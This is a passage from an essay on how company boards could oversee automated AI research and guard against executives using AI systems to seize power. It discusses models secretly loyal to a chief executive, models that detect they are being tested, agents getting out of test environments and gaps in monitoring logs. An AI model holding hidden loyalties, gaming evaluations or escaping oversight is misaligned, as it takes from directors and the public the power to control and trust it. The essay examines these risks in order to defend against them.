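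Automation would weaken this check gradually. The Decoder reports that in one of the futures Anthropic considers, companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi, and an executive with a doubtful plan might now need hundreds of them to cooperate. If 100 people could run the company, the executive could choose them for their loyalty, and the work would continue even if everyone else resigned.

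Staff are also one of the few sources of information directors have besides the chief executive. If AI systems had been doing Sutskever's and Murati's work in 2023, perhaps nobody would have written the memo about Altman.

The 2023 revolt also shows that staff do not always act as a check on executives, since they sided with Altman and defeated the board. If AI systems had been doing most of OpenAI's research, Microsoft's offer to hire everyone would have mattered much less, and the directors might have been able to replace Altman and carry on. Automation therefore gives more power to whoever controls access to the models. Today that is usually management, because it runs the computers and issues the passwords. For its legal power to dismiss a chief executive to work in practice, a board needs someone outside the chief executive's control who can immediately cut off the chief executive's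 access.

AI workers could in principle refuse orders too. Forethought recommends that developers train models not to help with illegitimate seizures of power. In the constitution that describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic tells the model to refuse such help even if Anthropic itself asks. Refusal may stop an employee, or an executive with only ordinary access. It is a much weaker safeguard against someone who controls training, because that person could train the next model to obey.

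### What a board could decide

Most of these dangers depend on decisions that a board, or a committee with enough authority, could make in advance. The rules in the second column are suggestions, and the last column lists the closest step that OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have taken.

| Decision | A possible rule | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Which internal uses need approval | A board committee approves any use of a new model to train, test or review its successor | Anthropic's 14-day wait, which is an experiment; OpenAI's limits on where researchers could run Astra |
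| Who may instruct the strongest models | Two people from different departments approve large tasks, and no executive has a private version | Both companies say that people remain in charge, without saying who |
| What the company logs | All instructions, including executives', in records that they cannot change | OpenAI has extended its monitoring of research systems |
| Who audits models for hidden loyalties | An outside evaluator with access to training records, who reports to the board | Apollo Research tests whether OpenAI's models work against the company |
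| What reaches directors, and how soon | Serious alerts within a day | Anthropic's risk reports, every three to six months |

A rule that covers only one model may slow automated research less than directors expect. On 7 August OpenAI restricted its model Astra to more secure research systems because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing that a large group of training workloads used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers switched to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction may well have made the research safer, since Astra was the model OpenAI was worried about, but it hardly reduced the total computing in use. A board that wants to slow automated research would also have to limit that total.

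**Instructions.** A two-person rule would matter most for tasks that use thousands of copies of a model or change how the company trains the next one. It would be a nuisance for ordinary coding, and researchers would soon look for ways around it. The rule also has to apply to the chief executive and other senior staff, because they are the people Forethought's scenarios are about.

Logs are useful only if they are complete and somebody reads them. The flaw that outside researchers found in OpenAI's monitoring could have left large gaps. A committee could have its own staff read a random sample of the logs each week, along with every executive instruction involving security, elections, government officials or the board itself.

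**Audits.** A model that was secretly loyal to OpenAI's chief executive might pass Apollo's tests, because its loyalty would not lead it to resist the people running the company. An auditor could look for such a loyalty by giving the model the same request in different people's names and comparing what it does. But Anthropic's prospectus calls a model's potential to detect that it is being tested a "significant limitation" on judging its safety, according to The Indian Express. The auditor would therefore also need to see who had changed the training data, when and why. Requiring a second person to approve every change would make it much harder for an insider to hide a loyalty in the model.

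Anthropic's interval of three to six months between risk reports suits a company whose models improve at a steady pace. In Christiano's scenario, the whole transition to superintelligence could happen within six months. Directors would need reports triggered by specific events, such as a model becoming able to do a certain share of research without help, or agents getting out of a test environment. If a rule had required such reports within one day, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would have heard about the suspicious activity of June 2026 in time to step in before the attack on Hugging Face.

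The White House accord could help with monitoring and reporting, but its four layers of control do not address hidden loyalties or who may command the models.

### Would a government stop a company that tried to seize power?

Many people find a corporate coup far-fetched. Governments have armies, police and courts. Even a developer with superhuman AI would depend on data centres, and the state can seize their chips and land or cut off their electricity. The executives would also be taking an enormous personal risk for power that most of them don't want.

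This is a strong objection to a sudden, open takeover by a company acting alone. It is weaker if the government itself depends on the company's models, or if the executives are working with political leaders. Hidden loyalties are dangerous partly because officials would not know whom to stop. Governments can also be slow. California took four months to sue OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

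An executive could also escape a board's control without being able to overthrow a government. Suppose a chief executive used AI systems to keep a company running after its staff had objected, and told the directors only what they wanted to hear. This might break no criminal law, so the police would have no reason to intervene, yet it would leave one person in control of some of the world's most powerful technology. Although this danger is smaller than a coup, it gives directors a stronger reason to act now because it would require far less capable AI.

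If a state took over a developer to prevent a coup, it would gain the developer's models, and its leaders could misuse them in the same ways as the company's executives. Forethought's report presents heads of state as no less of a concern than company executives, and recommends that several independent bodies have access to the most powerful systems.

### Can part-time directors follow this work?

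Directors usually have other jobs and meet a few times a year. Even full-time researchers may struggle to understand what thousands of AI agents did overnight. A committee that approved such work without understanding it could be worse than having no committee, because executives could use its approval to deflect blame.

However, directors can oversee the work without following it in detail. Audit committees supervise the accounts of very large companies without checking every payment. They choose an outside auditor, decide which problems must reach them and question the auditor without management in the room. A safety committee could work the same way if it had its own budget and a few technical staff whom the chief executive could not fire. Delaware law already lets directors rely on experts in this way.

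The comparison with accounting has limits. Accountants have agreed standards and centuries of practice, while evaluators are still working out how to detect a model that hides its aims. Boards can also usually wait until the next quarter to deal with a financial mistake. If automated research speeds up as much as Christiano fears, directors would need to be available within hours, and at least some would have to serve full-time.

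Directors might also use AI to read the records. But the company's own model may share the flaws or loyalties of the systems it is checking. A model trained before the suspected tampering would be safer, though it might miss what a newer, more capable system was doing. A rival's model would be more independent, but few companies would let one read their research.

The board can still refuse permission when even the experts cannot follow the work. Anthropic has told investors that it does not expect to be able to build models safely without meaningful human understanding. Its directors could hold management to that statement by asking, before each new training run, for the names of the people who understand what the AI systems changed, and by asking to question them in private.
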